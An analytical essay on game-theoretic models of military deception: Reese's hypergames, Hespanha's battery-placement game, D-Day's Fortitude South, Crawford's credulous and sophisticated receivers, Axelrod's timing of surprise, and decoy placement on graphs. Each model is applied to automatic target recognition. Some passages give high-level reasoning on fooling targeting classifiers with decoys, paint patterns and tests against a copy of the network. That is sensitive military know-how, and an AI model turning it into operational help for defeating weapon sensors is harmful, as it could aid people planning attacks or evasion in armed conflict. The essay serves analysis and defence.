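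Reese thought this helped to explain why tactical deception succeeds so often. Commanders who face an ambiguous report have only bad choices if they act now, so they are tempted to believe that the picture will clear up in time. Suppose that s = 3 and Purple makes this error, thinking p is 0.8 when it is really 0.3. Purple waits 71% of the time. If Green knows the true figure, it should lie every time, and Purple loses 1.7 on average, nearly three times what it would lose with a correct estimate. This is a hypergame, because the two sides play with different values of p and only Green knows it. The obvious advice for a deceiver is to leave the enemy little time while letting it think it has plenty.

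### The same choices for a classifier

Applying Reese's results to automatic target recognition is an extrapolation, and parts of the game carry over better than others.

Mixing is the hardest part of the game to apply to machine target recognition. A trained network gives the same image the same label every time, so a weapon that attacks whatever its software labels a launcher is in effect playing "believe" in every round. A deceiver who knows this should lie in every round, and in Reese's game with s = 3 the observer then loses 3 instead of 0.6. The randomness would have to come from outside the network, for example from a rule that sends a random share of confident detections for another check. The two-threshold policy that Muric and Minton analysed sends only doubtful cases to a person, so a good decoy, which the software labels confidently, would not be checked. Occasional random checks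 would not be enough either, since at p = 0.8 Reese's Purple checks 71% of its reports before acting.

For a machine, waiting means taking a second look or using a second sensor. Its p depends on whether this can distinguish a decoy from a real target, and whether it happens in time. If an infrared camera exposes 90% of decoys but the drone has enough fuel for a second pass only half the time, p is about 0.45, and the drone should not wait. A second pass with the same network from the same angle adds almost nothing, because the network is likely to repeat its error. Reese's planners, who were on the deceiving side, needed to know whether Purple would use infrared as well as ordinary photographs, and whether it could detect stray emissions from tank engines, before they could decide how good the dummies had to be.

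Deception would not work if attackers could take a second look without using scarce resources. Davis describes a model by Carroll and Grosu in which a computer network contains honeypots, fake systems that lure intruders. An intruder can probe any system before attacking it, and the probe always gives the right answer. An intruder with unlimited resources would probe everything, so the honeypots work only on intruders for whom probing uses scarce resources. A drone uses scarce fuel and time when it takes a second look at a target.

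The deceiver can get feedback by testing decoys against a copy of the classifier. In one respect this is better than the feedback from Ultra, because the deceiver can find out that a decoy fails before building a hundred of them. Moose's condition that the observer must not change during the probing also holds for a network between updates. But the deceiver cannot learn from the copy what an operator will do with the network's output or whether the weapon carries another sensor.

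That suggests keeping the second sensor secret, and Reese's numbers support doing so. With s = 3 and p = 0.8, Purple gains 0.43 on average if Green knows about the second look and lies less because of it. If Green does not know, the deceiver is the player with the wrong model of the game. Green goes on lying 40% of the time, and Purple can wait every time and gain 0.84. The advantage lasts until Green notices how many of its lies are failing.

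The size of s is the weakest part of the analogy. Reese's range of 3 to 5 comes from historical data on the value of surprise in battles, whereas a drone that hits a plywood launcher wastes one munition. If s is close to 1, the observer's disadvantage almost disappears. A large s is more plausible when the observer wastes a whole stock of scarce missiles than when it wastes a single shot.

### A deceiver who decides what the sensors may find

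Green can lie without loss because Reese assigns no penalty to using dummy tanks. Davis also found that few game-theoretic studies explicitly accounted for what a deceiver loses by deceiving. João Hespanha's chapter *Application and Value of Deception* analyses a game in which deceiving means placing forces less well than the deceiver otherwise could. The game first appeared in a paper by Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*.

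An attacker will strike one of two equally valuable sites, A or B, which a defender protects with three air-defence batteries. The defender is the deceiver and the attacker is the observer. The attacker's loss is 0 if the site it strikes has no batteries, c₁ if it has one, c₂ if it has two and 1 if it has all three, with 0 < c₁ ≤ c₂ < 1. The attacker wants to minimise this loss and the defender wants to maximise it.

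If the attacker knows nothing about the batteries, it should toss a coin to choose a site. The defender can put all three batteries at one randomly chosen site, which gives the attacker an average cost of ½, or split them two and one, which gives an average cost of (c₁ + c₂)/2. The defender picks the option with the higher average. With c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.8, for example, the defender does better by splitting them, and the attacker's average cost is 0.6.

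In the next case, the defender can hide its batteries perfectly and choose whether to show one. It might show the lone battery at the weaker site, so that the attacker goes to the site that looks empty and meets two. Hespanha calls an attacker naive if it avoids the site where it has detected something, counter-deceptive if it strikes that site, and blind if it ignores what it has detected. In equilibrium the trick gains nothing against an attacker who, unlike the victim of Jones's telephone hoax, knows that the signal may be false. The attacker can keep its average loss from exceeding 0.6 by tossing a coin to choose a site, whatever it is shown, and the defender can keep that loss from falling below 0.6 by showing nothing.

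Real sensors sometimes miss a battery in the open and sometimes find one under a net. Suppose the batteries are split, and let a be the probability that the attacker's sensors detect something at the stronger site and b the probability that they detect something at the weaker one. A naive attacker, who tosses a coin when the two readings are the same, has an average cost of:

½(c₁ + c₂) − ½(c₂ − c₁)(a − b)

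The second term is the value of the sensors. They help only to the extent that they detect something more often at the stronger site than at the weaker one. The defender can shrink this difference by hiding the two batteries at the stronger site and leaving the single battery at the weaker site uncovered.

Hespanha and colleagues give an explicit formula for such sensors. If they find each hidden battery with probability h and each uncovered one with probability v, then a = 2h − h² for two hidden batteries and b = v for a single uncovered one. Hespanha's chapter calls sensors trustworthy if a is at least as large as b even under this trick. With h = 0.5, a is 0.75, and the solution for c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.8 depends on v:

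| Chance of finding an uncovered battery (v) | Trustworthy? | What the defender does with the lone battery | What the attacker does | Attacker's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Covering it makes no difference | Avoids the site with a detection | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | Yes | Always leaves it uncovered | Avoids the site with a detection | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | No | Leaves it uncovered 62.5% of the time | Tosses a coin | 0.60 |

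In the middle row, the attacker knows about the trick but should still act on its sensors, because they remain slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The defender has removed four fifths of the sensors' value in that row and all of it in the last row.

In the last row, the defender covers the lone battery 37.5% of the time to keep detections from revealing the weaker site. If it always left the battery uncovered, the sensors would detect something at the weaker site 90% of the time and at the stronger site only 75% of the time. A detection would then point to the weaker site, and the attacker could gain by striking where it had found something. A signal that a deceiver inverts too regularly is as informative as a true one. Covering the battery at the chosen rate lowers the average detection rate at the weaker site to 75% as well, so a detection no longer indicates which site is weaker.

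The observer should therefore ignore its information if the sensors are untrustworthy and the defender loses nothing by splitting the batteries (c₁ + c₂ is at least 1). The defender still has to keep deceiving to stop the attacker from using its sensors. If the defender in the last row gave up the trick and covered everything, the attacker could go back to using them and reduce its cost to 0.55. The 2000 paper is therefore misleading when it concludes that deception becomes useless against an intelligent opponent when information is highly manipulable, because the opponent ignores it.

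If c₁ + c₂ is below 1, the defender would rather put all three batteries at one site, but the trick requires a split. It therefore chooses randomly between the two, and the attacker sometimes acts on its sensors even though they are untrustworthy. Hespanha's explanation is that the defender limits deception because it now gives up too much by deceiving. The solution supports this only when hidden batteries are hard to find. With c₁ = 0.2, c₂ = 0.6, h = 0.05 and v = 0.95, the defender uses the trick 29% of the time. With h = 0.5 and v = 0.9, this rises to 94%, because three hidden batteries at one site would be too easy to detect. The attacker's average cost in that case is 0.41, compared with 0.5 if it had no sensors.

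Hespanha and colleagues point out that the condition for an untrustworthy sensor, v > 2h − h², covers a large part of the possible combinations of v and h, and they infer that it is likely to occur in practice. It covers two thirds of them if hidden batteries are never easier to find than uncovered ones. But that fraction doesn't measure how many of the sensors armies own meet the condition. An engineer could measure a and b for a particular ATR system on a test range, with some real vehicles under nets and others in the open.

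Such a test would be more informative than the usual accuracy score, because every battery in this game is real. A perfect classifier would correctly label the uncovered battery, and the attacker would be no better off. Better recognition of visible objects can even hurt the attacker by raising v. The attacker needs a higher h, meaning sensors that find more of what is hidden.

### Deception between players who make no mistake

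Hespanha's attacker knows the rules, the payoffs and exactly how often the defender uses the trick. It can still be deceived, because it doesn't know whether the defender is using the trick in a particular case. In the middle row of the table, the sensors detect something only at the stronger site in 22.5% of cases and only at the weaker site in 17.5%. After a single detection, the attacker therefore correctly estimates a 56% chance that it has found the stronger site, and it rightly strikes the other one. In the remaining 44% of those cases, it runs into two batteries. Had the defender covered the lone battery, misleading detections of this kind would have made up 12.5% of all cases instead of 17.5%.

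Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. A message can meet this definition even if it is true and the receiver is rational, so a real battery left uncovered can deceive. In Reese's game, Green's lie leaves Purple 40% confident of the right valley, whereas an honest report would have left it 60% confident. Sobel notes that mixed-strategy equilibria in zero-sum games are typically deceptive in this sense if one player has private information and the other observes that player's actions.

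Not all economists accept this. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel discusses, define deception as inducing false beliefs, which they consider incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis. Sobel's own definition is also awkward for Hespanha's game. Somebody who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it, so no deception takes place in the last row of the table, where the trick works best. For military purposes, the test Daniel and colleagues proposed, the deceiver's gain, is more useful. By that test the trick succeeds in the last row, because it raises the attacker's cost from 0.55 to 0.60.

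A player who reasons correctly can be misled when its computation is limited, as well as when its information is incomplete. Hespanha's chapter describes a game in which both players see the whole board, but one can calculate only a fixed number of moves ahead. The other player can tempt it with a move that looks good over those moves but turns out badly later. People regularly beat chess computers this way until the machines became fast enough.

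The deceiver in these games acts once. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a sequence of moves. A defender knows which of several sites is the real asset. At each step, the defender reinforces one site while an attacker, who sees where the reinforcements go, moves through a network towards a site of its choice. The defender wants to build up as many resources as possible at the real asset before the attacker arrives. Reinforcing a decoy may send the attacker the wrong way, but it leaves fewer resources for the real asset.

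The attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose two sites are equally likely to be the real one, and the defender reinforces the real one 70% of the time. After one observed reinforcement the attacker is 70% sure, and after two at the same site about 84% sure. If the defender divides its reinforcements equally, the attacker learns nothing, but half the reinforcements are wasted. Pan and colleagues show that a linear programme, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation, can find the equilibrium. They report that the defender deceives only where this improves its result, in contrast to earlier methods that rewarded confusion for its own sake.

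The attacker in Hespanha's model knows the possible sites, how likely each is to be the real one, and the defender's whole strategy, including the probability of each trick. Even so, it has no better reply than the one it chooses. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) assumes instead that the victim sees payoffs the deceiver has altered, up to a fixed limit, and chooses its best reply to those. The victim is playing the wrong game, as the French were in 1940, and would choose differently if it saw the real payoffs.

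## D-Day: who believes a lie, and when to use one

Unlike the French staff of 1940, the German command in France in the spring of 1944 had not left a route off its list. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, records that the Germans could tell from the range of Allied fighters and the preparations in England that the landing would come somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that decided what Britain's double agents should report, and wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report. Germany thought the agents were its spies in Britain, but they worked for MI5, the British security service. They could not conceal the invasion, but they could influence which end of that coast the Germans guarded and for how long.

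Operation Fortitude South convinced the Germans that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais and that Normandy was a diversion. The planners built the story around the First United States Army Group in south-east England, to which they assigned one real American army and one invented British one. They supported it with agents' reports, simulated radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Three days after the landings of 6 June, the agent Garbo reported that Britain had held 75 divisions on D-Day, when the true number was about 50, and that no unit of this army group had joined the attack. British intelligence had expected the fiction to last ten days at most, according to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had stopped or recalled divisions bound from Calais to Normandy, or had decided not to send them.

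Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. According to Masterman, about seven offensive divisions were held near Calais for a fortnight, whereas according to The Cipher Brief, 21 divisions stayed there through July and August. Seven weeks is a fairer estimate, because by 26 July the German command in France no longer expected a second landing and troops were starting to leave the Calais area. Belief in the army group lasted longer, until August according to English Heritage's *D-Day’s Bodyguard*. According to Masterman, a Japanese attaché in Stockholm reported the group's break-up only on 25 October.

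Some historians doubt that the deception kept the divisions there. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that the landings could have succeeded without it and that writers exaggerate its effect on the German army. HistoryNet, citing Barbier's book, now questions the familiar story that Garbo's reports held an entire German army at Calais. The Germans also had other reasons to stay. Masterman cites newspaper reports that General Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, said the garrison was there partly to protect the V-weapon launching sites. To measure what the deception achieved, one has to compare what the Germans did with what they would have done without it.

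### What a false belief is worth

Irwin Greenberg modeled the value of this kind of deception in 1982. In his model, a decision maker chooses among several alternatives, and the payoff depends on a state that a hostile opponent has chosen. The opponent uses deception to make the decision maker misjudge how likely that state is. Greenberg defined the deception's value from the payoff matrix and the misjudged likelihoods, and illustrated it with a simplified version of the Normandy planning.

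The table illustrates such a measure with invented numbers for German losses, which are also the Allies' gains. An undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy because the crossing is shorter and the route to Germany is more direct.

| | Allies land at Calais | Allies land in Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Germans guard Calais** | 0 | 1 |
| **Germans guard Normandy** | 1.5 | 0 |

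Let p be the German estimate of the chance that the landing will come at Calais. Guarding Calais then costs the Germans 1 − p on average, and guarding Normandy costs them 1.5p, so they should guard Calais whenever p is above 0.4. Suppose the Allies are going to Normandy and the Germans, left to themselves, would have put the chance of Calais at 30%. They would have guarded Normandy and lost nothing. If false reports raise their estimate to 70%, they guard Calais and lose 1, so the deception is worth 1 to the Allies. For a landing at place s:

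Value = L(d(p′), s) − L(d(p), s)

Here p is the undeceived estimate, p′ is the false one, d is the best defence for a given estimate, and L is the resulting loss.

If the Germans had started at 50%, the same reports might have taken them to 90%. They would have been more confident of the wrong answer, but the deception would have gained the Allies nothing, because the Germans would have guarded Calais anyway. This agrees with Daniel and colleagues' rule that a deception's success is measured by the deceiver's gain, not the victim's belief.

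In these terms, Barbier's doubts suggest that the German estimate for Calais may have been above the threshold before Garbo sent any messages. This is more plausible for the morning of 6 June than for the weeks that followed. The landing was strong evidence that Normandy was the real target, and every Allied division that the Germans identified there added to it. Their estimate for Calais should have dropped quickly unless something kept it up, as an army group apparently still waiting in south-east England would have done. If this is right, most of the value of Fortitude South came from delaying the Germans' change of mind.

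The threshold also matters to anyone who builds decoys to fool an ATR system. If a weapon attacks anything its software scores above 0.8 as a launcher, a strip of foil that raises a decoy's score from 0.75 to 0.85 will draw an attack, but raising the score further to 0.99 gains the deceiver nothing.

Greenberg's measure takes the false estimate as given and does not explain why anyone would let an enemy's message change their estimate.

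### A free message between enemies

The economist Vincent Crawford took up that question in 2003. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford 2019) later described two puzzles about D-Day. Why did the Germans let an easily faked message from their enemy influence them? And if the Allies expected the Germans to believe such a message, why did they not feint at Normandy and land at Calais, the better prize?

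The game has the same form as the table above, with an undefended Calais worth a, where a is larger than 1 (1.5 in the example). Before acting, the Allies send a message that means either "Calais" or "Normandy". Sending it does not reduce their payoff, and they can still attack either place.

If both sides are fully rational and know it, the message has no effect. Any information in it would help the Germans and, because the two sides' interests are opposed, hurt the Allies, who would therefore stop providing it. The game then reduces to a version of matching pennies. The Allies land at Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), or 40%, and the Germans guard Normandy with the same probability. The Allies gain a/(1 + a), or 0.6, on average. Crawford objects that deception is common and succeeds even when one side's gain is the other's loss.

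The 2003 model therefore adds players who reason only a step or two ahead, whom Crawford calls "mortal". Credulous German players believe the message and guard the place it names, while inverters assume it is a lie and guard the other place. Each simple Allied player expects to fool the Germans and so attacks Calais, the more valuable target. Some of them announce Normandy because they expect the Germans to believe it, and others announce Calais because they expect the Germans to invert it. Each side also has sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and choose the best response to the mix.

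Consider a sophisticated German. Every simple attacker lands at Calais, whatever the message was. As long as such attackers are common enough, the sophisticated German should guard Calais after either message. A sophisticated Allied planner who knows this can compare four plans. The table gives the average gain from each, for three possible mixtures of Germans:

| German credulous / inverters / sophisticated | Announce Calais, land in Normandy | Announce Normandy, land in Normandy | Announce Normandy, land at Calais | Announce Calais, land at Calais |
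|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 10% / 40% | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | **1.20** | 0.15 |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The top row shows what happened in 1944, when the Allies announced Calais and landed in Normandy. The credulous Germans guard Calais because they believe the message. The sophisticated ones also guard it, for a different reason, so only the inverters are waiting in Normandy. If the Allies had feinted at Normandy and landed at Calais, the credulous Germans would have been out of position, but the sophisticated ones would have been waiting there. The Allies chose Normandy, the less valuable target, because a sophisticated enemy would leave it unguarded.

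The reverse plan is better when very few Germans are sophisticated, as in the middle row. The better plan changes when the sophisticated share equals (a − 1) times the credulous share. In the example, the Allies should feint at Calais as long as there is at least one sophisticated German for every two credulous ones.

In the bottom row, half of the Germans invert messages, and the Allies do best by telling the truth. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming waits in ambush on the worse of two escape routes and lights campfires there. Cao Cao, who is fleeing, has read that a show of force conceals weakness, so he takes the fires for a bluff and walks into the ambush.

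The sophisticated German loses to the sophisticated Ally without making a mistake. Suppose that 30% of attackers are sophisticated, 30% are simple ones who announce Calais, and 40% are simple ones who announce Normandy. After a "Calais" message, the attacker is equally likely to be sophisticated or simple. Guarding Calais loses 0.5 on average and guarding Normandy loses 0.75, so a staff that fully suspects a trick should still stay at Calais. Averaged over all attackers, a sophisticated German loses 0.30, an inverter 0.45 and a credulous German 0.90.

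The advantage over credulous defenders shrinks as more of the other players become sophisticated. If at least 60% of attackers are sophisticated, and neither the credulous nor the inverters make up more than 40% of defenders, the ordinary solution returns. Sophisticated players adjust their mixtures so that every plan yields 0.6, and the credulous defender loses no more than anyone else. If more than 40% of defenders are credulous, the sophisticated defenders can no longer compensate. An attacker who announces Normandy and lands at Calais then gains at least 1.5 times the credulous share whatever the other defenders do, which is more than 0.6.

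### Was the message free?

Crawford concedes that the real history was much more complex. The weakest part of the explanation is the share of German officers assumed to be credulous in 1944, which nobody has measured. An analyst who knows the outcome can choose shares that produce it, as with Bennett and Dando's tables for 1940.

The planners' records offer some independent support. Masterman reports that they feared what Crawford's inverters do. If the Germans stopped believing an agent, they might read the agent's messages "in reverse" and find the true target. For a time, the officers in charge of the deception wanted to drop every agent except Garbo and his invented sub-agents for this reason, but MI5 persuaded them to keep the others for supporting roles. MI5 also kept revising its estimate of how far the Germans trusted each agent, based on the questions they asked, the money they paid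 and the messages the British intercepted. The Allies could therefore pick the channels on which the Germans were most likely to believe a lie, rather than guess what share of all German officers would believe it.

Masterman's account fits the assumption of a free message less well. He thought speculation and rumour had little effect on German staff officers, who wanted facts about units and their locations and drew their own conclusions. The agents had spent years supplying true facts to earn the Germans' trust. When the real formations reached France, the Germans checked earlier reports about them against prisoners and found the reports accurate, which gave them more reason to believe the reports about formations still in England. The Allies therefore had to give away real information to support the lie. Simulating radio traffic also took people, and in June 1943 the planners had too few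 and had to postpone the radio part of an earlier scheme to invent divisions.

Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee, whose work on feints gave Crawford the example of Fortitude, model a signal that ties up real forces. An attacker divides forces between two sites, and the defender sees the division imperfectly before deciding what to guard. Forces sent to the false site are unavailable for the real attack. This gives the defender a reason to take the signal seriously, since a real attack also requires assembling troops. It also limits the feint, because a very convincing one would leave too few troops for the landing. Fortitude South had elements of both models. Its dummy landing craft took no soldiers away from Normandy, but its phantom army group included a real American army, which was part of the deception until it crossed the Channel about a month after D-Day.

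Both models end when the attacker lands. For the weeks after that, the planners also wanted to present Normandy as the first of two attacks, with the second still to come at Calais. This part of the plan could work even if every German knew where the Allies had landed.

### An observer that believes everything

A fixed classifier resembles Crawford's credulous receiver in the most important respect, because it labels anything shaped like a launcher as a launcher unless it was trained to tell decoys from real objects.

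If such a classifier alone directs a weapon, every observer is credulous, and the deceiver can try for the more valuable outcome. Suppose an army can move its launchers along a good road, worth 1.5 if the enemy's drones are elsewhere, or along a poor track, worth 1. The drones can cover only one route, and they go wherever their software first detects launchers. The army should put dummies on the track, wait for the drones to go there, and then use the road.

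Sophisticated drone operators know that the software can mistake a dummy for a launcher and that some of their opponents will try the obvious trick. They keep the drones over the road whatever the software reports, because they lose more if a convoy gets through there. The deceiver's best plan is then the one from 1944, with dummies on the road and launchers on the track. This cuts the deceiver's gain from 1.5 to 1, even though the operators haven't improved the software or identified any dummies. If the operators know that their opponents are sophisticated too, they can choose at random which route the drones cover and cut the gain to 0.6.

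An army may have both kinds of drone. By the same arithmetic, the deceiver should put the dummies on the track only if more than two thirds of the drones act on the software alone. Below that share, it should plan for the operators. To use this rule, the deceiver must know the share, which the other side has good reason to hide.

A classifier differs from a credulous person in how it interprets a message. In Crawford's model, both sides understand a message's literal meaning, but a classifier relies on image features that even its designers may not be able to describe. A dummy that would convince any officer may get a low score from the software, and a pattern that any officer would recognize as paint may keep the software from detecting a truck. The deceiver has to design the message around the features the classifier uses and, if an operator checks the image, make it convincing to the operator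 as well. These requirements can conflict, because strange paint that lowers the software's score may attract the operator's attention.

Retraining can also turn a believer into something like an inverter. Suppose engineers collect pictures of plywood launchers and teach the network to reject them. If most of those decoys stood in the open without wheel tracks, the network may learn to treat every launcher without tracks as a decoy. A crew could then protect a real launcher by brushing out its tracks and leaving it in plain view. Like Kongming with his campfires, the crew would be showing the truth to an observer trained to reject it. The operators could not detect this problem from the overall accuracy score, which may well have risen after the retraining.

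Sophisticated operators therefore need to know which errors would hurt them most, as well as how often the software is right, and to keep some cover against those errors even when the software indicates that the danger is elsewhere. This uses drones and attention every day, including the many days when nobody is trying to deceive them.

### Saving a trick for a great occasion

The British mostly held back from using their double agents to mislead the Germans about convoys and raids. Through the middle years of the war, the agents sent true but harmless information mixed with some falsehoods, and took part in smaller deceptions that did not put them at great risk. MI5 was waiting for what Masterman calls "the great final deception which would pay ten times over" for everything it had given away.

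In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod drew a general problem from this. Double agents, broken codes and new weapons can all produce surprise, but using one risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or wait for something more important. Axelrod assumed that the owner knows what is at stake today and how often larger stakes occur, but not when they will come. The best policy in this model is to use the resource if the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise keep it.

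One of Axelrod's examples is a dice game in which the player loses money while waiting for a good roll. Accepting any roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the best result, while holding out for a six loses $3. Waiting therefore helps only up to a point, even when there is no risk of losing the resource.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to attacks on computer networks, with two numbers for the resource. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works if the owner does not. A discount factor w makes a gain next period worth less than the same gain today. If π is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and G is their average size when they do, the resource is worth:

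V = πG / [1 − wP + πw(P − S)]

Suppose an army has found a paint pattern that hides vehicles from the enemy's classifier. In one period out of ten, the army has a major operation to conceal and the stakes are 10. In the other periods, the stakes are 1. If the army uses the pattern, the enemy usually notices and retrains the classifier, so the pattern keeps working with probability 0.2. If the army doesn't use it, the pattern is certain to keep working. The discount factor is 0.9.

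If the army saves the pattern for major operations, there is a 10% chance each period of gaining 10 and keeping a fifth of the trick's future value, and a 90% chance of simply waiting:

V = 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V) + 0.9 × (0.9 × V)

This gives V = 1/0.172, or about 5.8. If the army uses the pattern in every period while it lasts, its average gain per use is 1.9:

V = 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V

Here V is 1.9/0.82, or about 2.3. Saving the pattern is worth two and a half times as much as using it at once.

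Now suppose that the enemy updates its classifier regularly, whether or not anyone has fooled it, and that these updates cut the factor from 0.9 to 0.5. That corresponds to a 44% chance in each period that an update happens to ruin the trick. The order reverses:

| Factor per period | Save it for stakes of 10 | Use it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The two policies are equally good at a factor of about 0.58. Below that, the army is saving a pattern that will probably stop working before it is needed. A major operation comes once in ten periods on average, and with updates this frequent, the chance that an unused pattern still works after ten periods is about 0.3%.

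Whether to save a deception for a great occasion therefore depends on how the observer learns. If engineers retrain only after they notice a failure, the deceiver has reason to wait, because the trick is safe until its first use. Regular retraining on fresh images encourages immediate use, even if the engineers never discover what the trick was. A deceiver should also use a trick freely if the enemy rarely notices being fooled. With a factor of 0.9, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the trick survives about 88% of its uses. Axelrod and Iliev identify the same influences in general terms. Low stealth, high persistence and rare but very large stakes favour waiting, which has no benefit if the stakes never vary.

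Axelrod and Iliev's main real case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant. It relied on four software flaws that the vendors had not yet found, any of which they might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had also hidden it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. The model favours using such a weapon early, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that this is what happened. They also apply the model to an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. That attack had poor stealth, and they explain its immediate use by the high stakes. But an analyst who sets the stakes after the event can make the model fit almost any timing. The model is more useful as a guide for someone who has to choose the numbers beforehand.

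### What the double agents add to the rule

The agents' history shows how hard those numbers are to estimate. By 1944 the agents' persistence was well below one, because too many people knew about them and the German service that ran them was collapsing. In early May the Germans lured one of their own officers, whom the British called Artist, from Lisbon to Germany. Artist was secretly helping the British and knew enough to expose several agents. MI5 had to stop using Tricycle, an important agent, a month before D-Day. Masterman thinks the system could hardly have survived if the invasion had been delayed until the end of the year.

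Their stealth, on the other hand, was far better than expected. MI5 had assumed that the D-Day deception would expose all the agents. Instead, the Germans seem to have concluded that the Allies had intended to attack Calais and had dropped the plan because Normandy was going so well. A false prediction need not discredit its source if the victim can find an innocent reason for its failure. In May 1944 the agent Bronx sent the Germans a coded telegram, ostensibly about money for a dentist, warning of a landing in the Bay of Biscay that never came. In March 1945 they asked Bronx to use much the same code to announce the next invasion.

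In Axelrod's rule, a resource keeps its value while unused, but a double agent who never reports anything is no use to either side. MI5 staged fake sabotage, including an explosion at a generating station, partly to maintain the reputation of the two agents supposedly responsible. Using a double agent in small ways can raise the chance that the deception will work when it matters most. A paint pattern needs no reputation, because earlier exposure does not change how a classifier without memory responds to it. The simple form of the model therefore suits machine target recognition better than the spies that inspired it.

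A more serious omission is that the model includes no outcome worse than losing the trick. The British feared one: if the Germans saw through an agent's lies, they could work out from them that the real target was Normandy. A camouflage pattern can do similar harm if the enemy has secretly retrained its software to recognise it, because the paint then marks out the vehicles that the army most wanted to hide. Adding such a loss to the model makes a long wait less attractive, because the army doesn't learn while it waits whether the unused pattern still works. It could test the pattern on a few unimportant vehicles first, but that would show the pattern to the enemy.

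If the enemy follows the threshold rule and saves its best deceptions for an offensive, a sensor's good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform during one. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes are large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. This could happen if users come to trust a system over hundreds of routine detections, then rely on it most on the day the enemy has chosen to deceive them.

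The rule also assumes that one owner decides when to use the deception. This was nearly true for the double agents, because a single committee had to approve what they sent, and a senior board reviewed which of them were fit for strategic deception. But anyone who can copy a trick made of paint or netting can use it. The stakes are always high for the crew of a single truck, so they will use the pattern right away, and the enemy will have photographed it long before the general staff has an offensive to hide.

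## Decoys placed by algorithm: hypergames on graphs and honey drones

An army with a dozen dummies has to decide where to put them as well as when to use them, and there can be more possible layouts than a staff could compare by hand. Abhishek Kulkarni, Jie Fu and their colleagues use algorithms to compute where to place decoys. They wrote 11 of the 49 papers on hypergames for software agents that Trencsenyi and colleagues examined, more than any other group. In their models, two players move around a graph, which is a set of places with roads between them, and one player has the wrong labels for some of the places. The main application is computer security, where the decoys are fake systems that lure intruders, but the method suits any conflict that an analyst can draw as a map.

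### One map with two sets of labels

Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Labeling*, start from a map on which both players agree. Both know the places, the roads, and which player chooses the next road at each place. They disagree only about what is at some of the places. A labelling function L gives the facts that are true at each place s, such as "there is a depot here". The deceiver's labels, L₁, are correct, and the observer's labels, L₂, are not:

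L₁(s) = L(s) for every place s

L₂(s) ≠ L(s) for at least one place s

A dummy depot makes L₂ wrong at one place, and camouflage over the real depot makes it wrong at another. Let G₁ be the game with the true labels and G₂ the game with the observer's labels. The whole conflict is then a level 2 hypergame:

H² = ⟨H¹, G₂⟩, with H¹ = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩

The deceiver sees both games. The observer sees only G₂ and takes it for the real one.

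The map below reduces the paper's eight-place example to six places and adds a convoy. The convoy wants to reach its depot, and the observer wants to stop it from ever getting there. At two junctions the observer's drones can block one of the roads, so the observer decides where the convoy goes next. The observer has mistaken a dummy for the depot and the real, camouflaged depot for a farm.

| Place | Who chooses the next road | Roads lead to | True label | Observer's label |
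|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | Convoy | Bridge | None | None |
| Bridge | Observer | Camp, Fork | None | None |
| Fork | Observer | Crossroads, Depot | None | None |
| Crossroads | Convoy | Fork, Dummy | None | None |
| Depot | Nobody (the journey ends) | – | Depot | None |
| Dummy | Nobody (the journey ends) | – | None | Depot |

An analyst works backwards to find the places from which the convoy can win. The analyst starts with the set of places labelled as depots, then adds each place where the convoy chooses and at least one road leads into the set, and each place where the observer chooses and every road leads into the set. This step is repeated until the set stops growing. The convoy can force its way to a depot from any place in the final set, while the observer can keep it from reaching one if it starts anywhere else.

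With the true labels, the set starts with only the Depot. The only road to the Depot comes from the Fork, where the observer can go to the Crossroads instead, so the set never grows. An observer with correct labels would win from the other five places.

With the observer's labels, the set starts with only the Dummy. The Crossroads joins because the convoy can drive from there to the Dummy. The Fork doesn't join, because the observer can send the convoy from there to the supposed farm. In its own game, the observer must keep the convoy away from the Crossroads, so at the Fork it sends the convoy to the supposed farm, which is the real depot. The observer reasons correctly from its labels, but they make its only safe move in the true game look like a blunder.

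### Moves that would give the trick away

The observer also sees how the convoy drives. If the convoy does something that makes no sense in the observer's game, the observer may realise that its labels are wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore look for deceptions that are stealthy. They call a move rational in the observer's game if it keeps the player who makes it inside the region from which, on the observer's labels, that player can win. A player who has already lost on those labels may do anything. A stealthy deceptive winning strategy has to meet two conditions:

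- Until the deceiver reaches a place from which it really can win, it makes only moves that are rational in the observer's game.
- It reaches such a place against every observer whose own moves are rational in that game.

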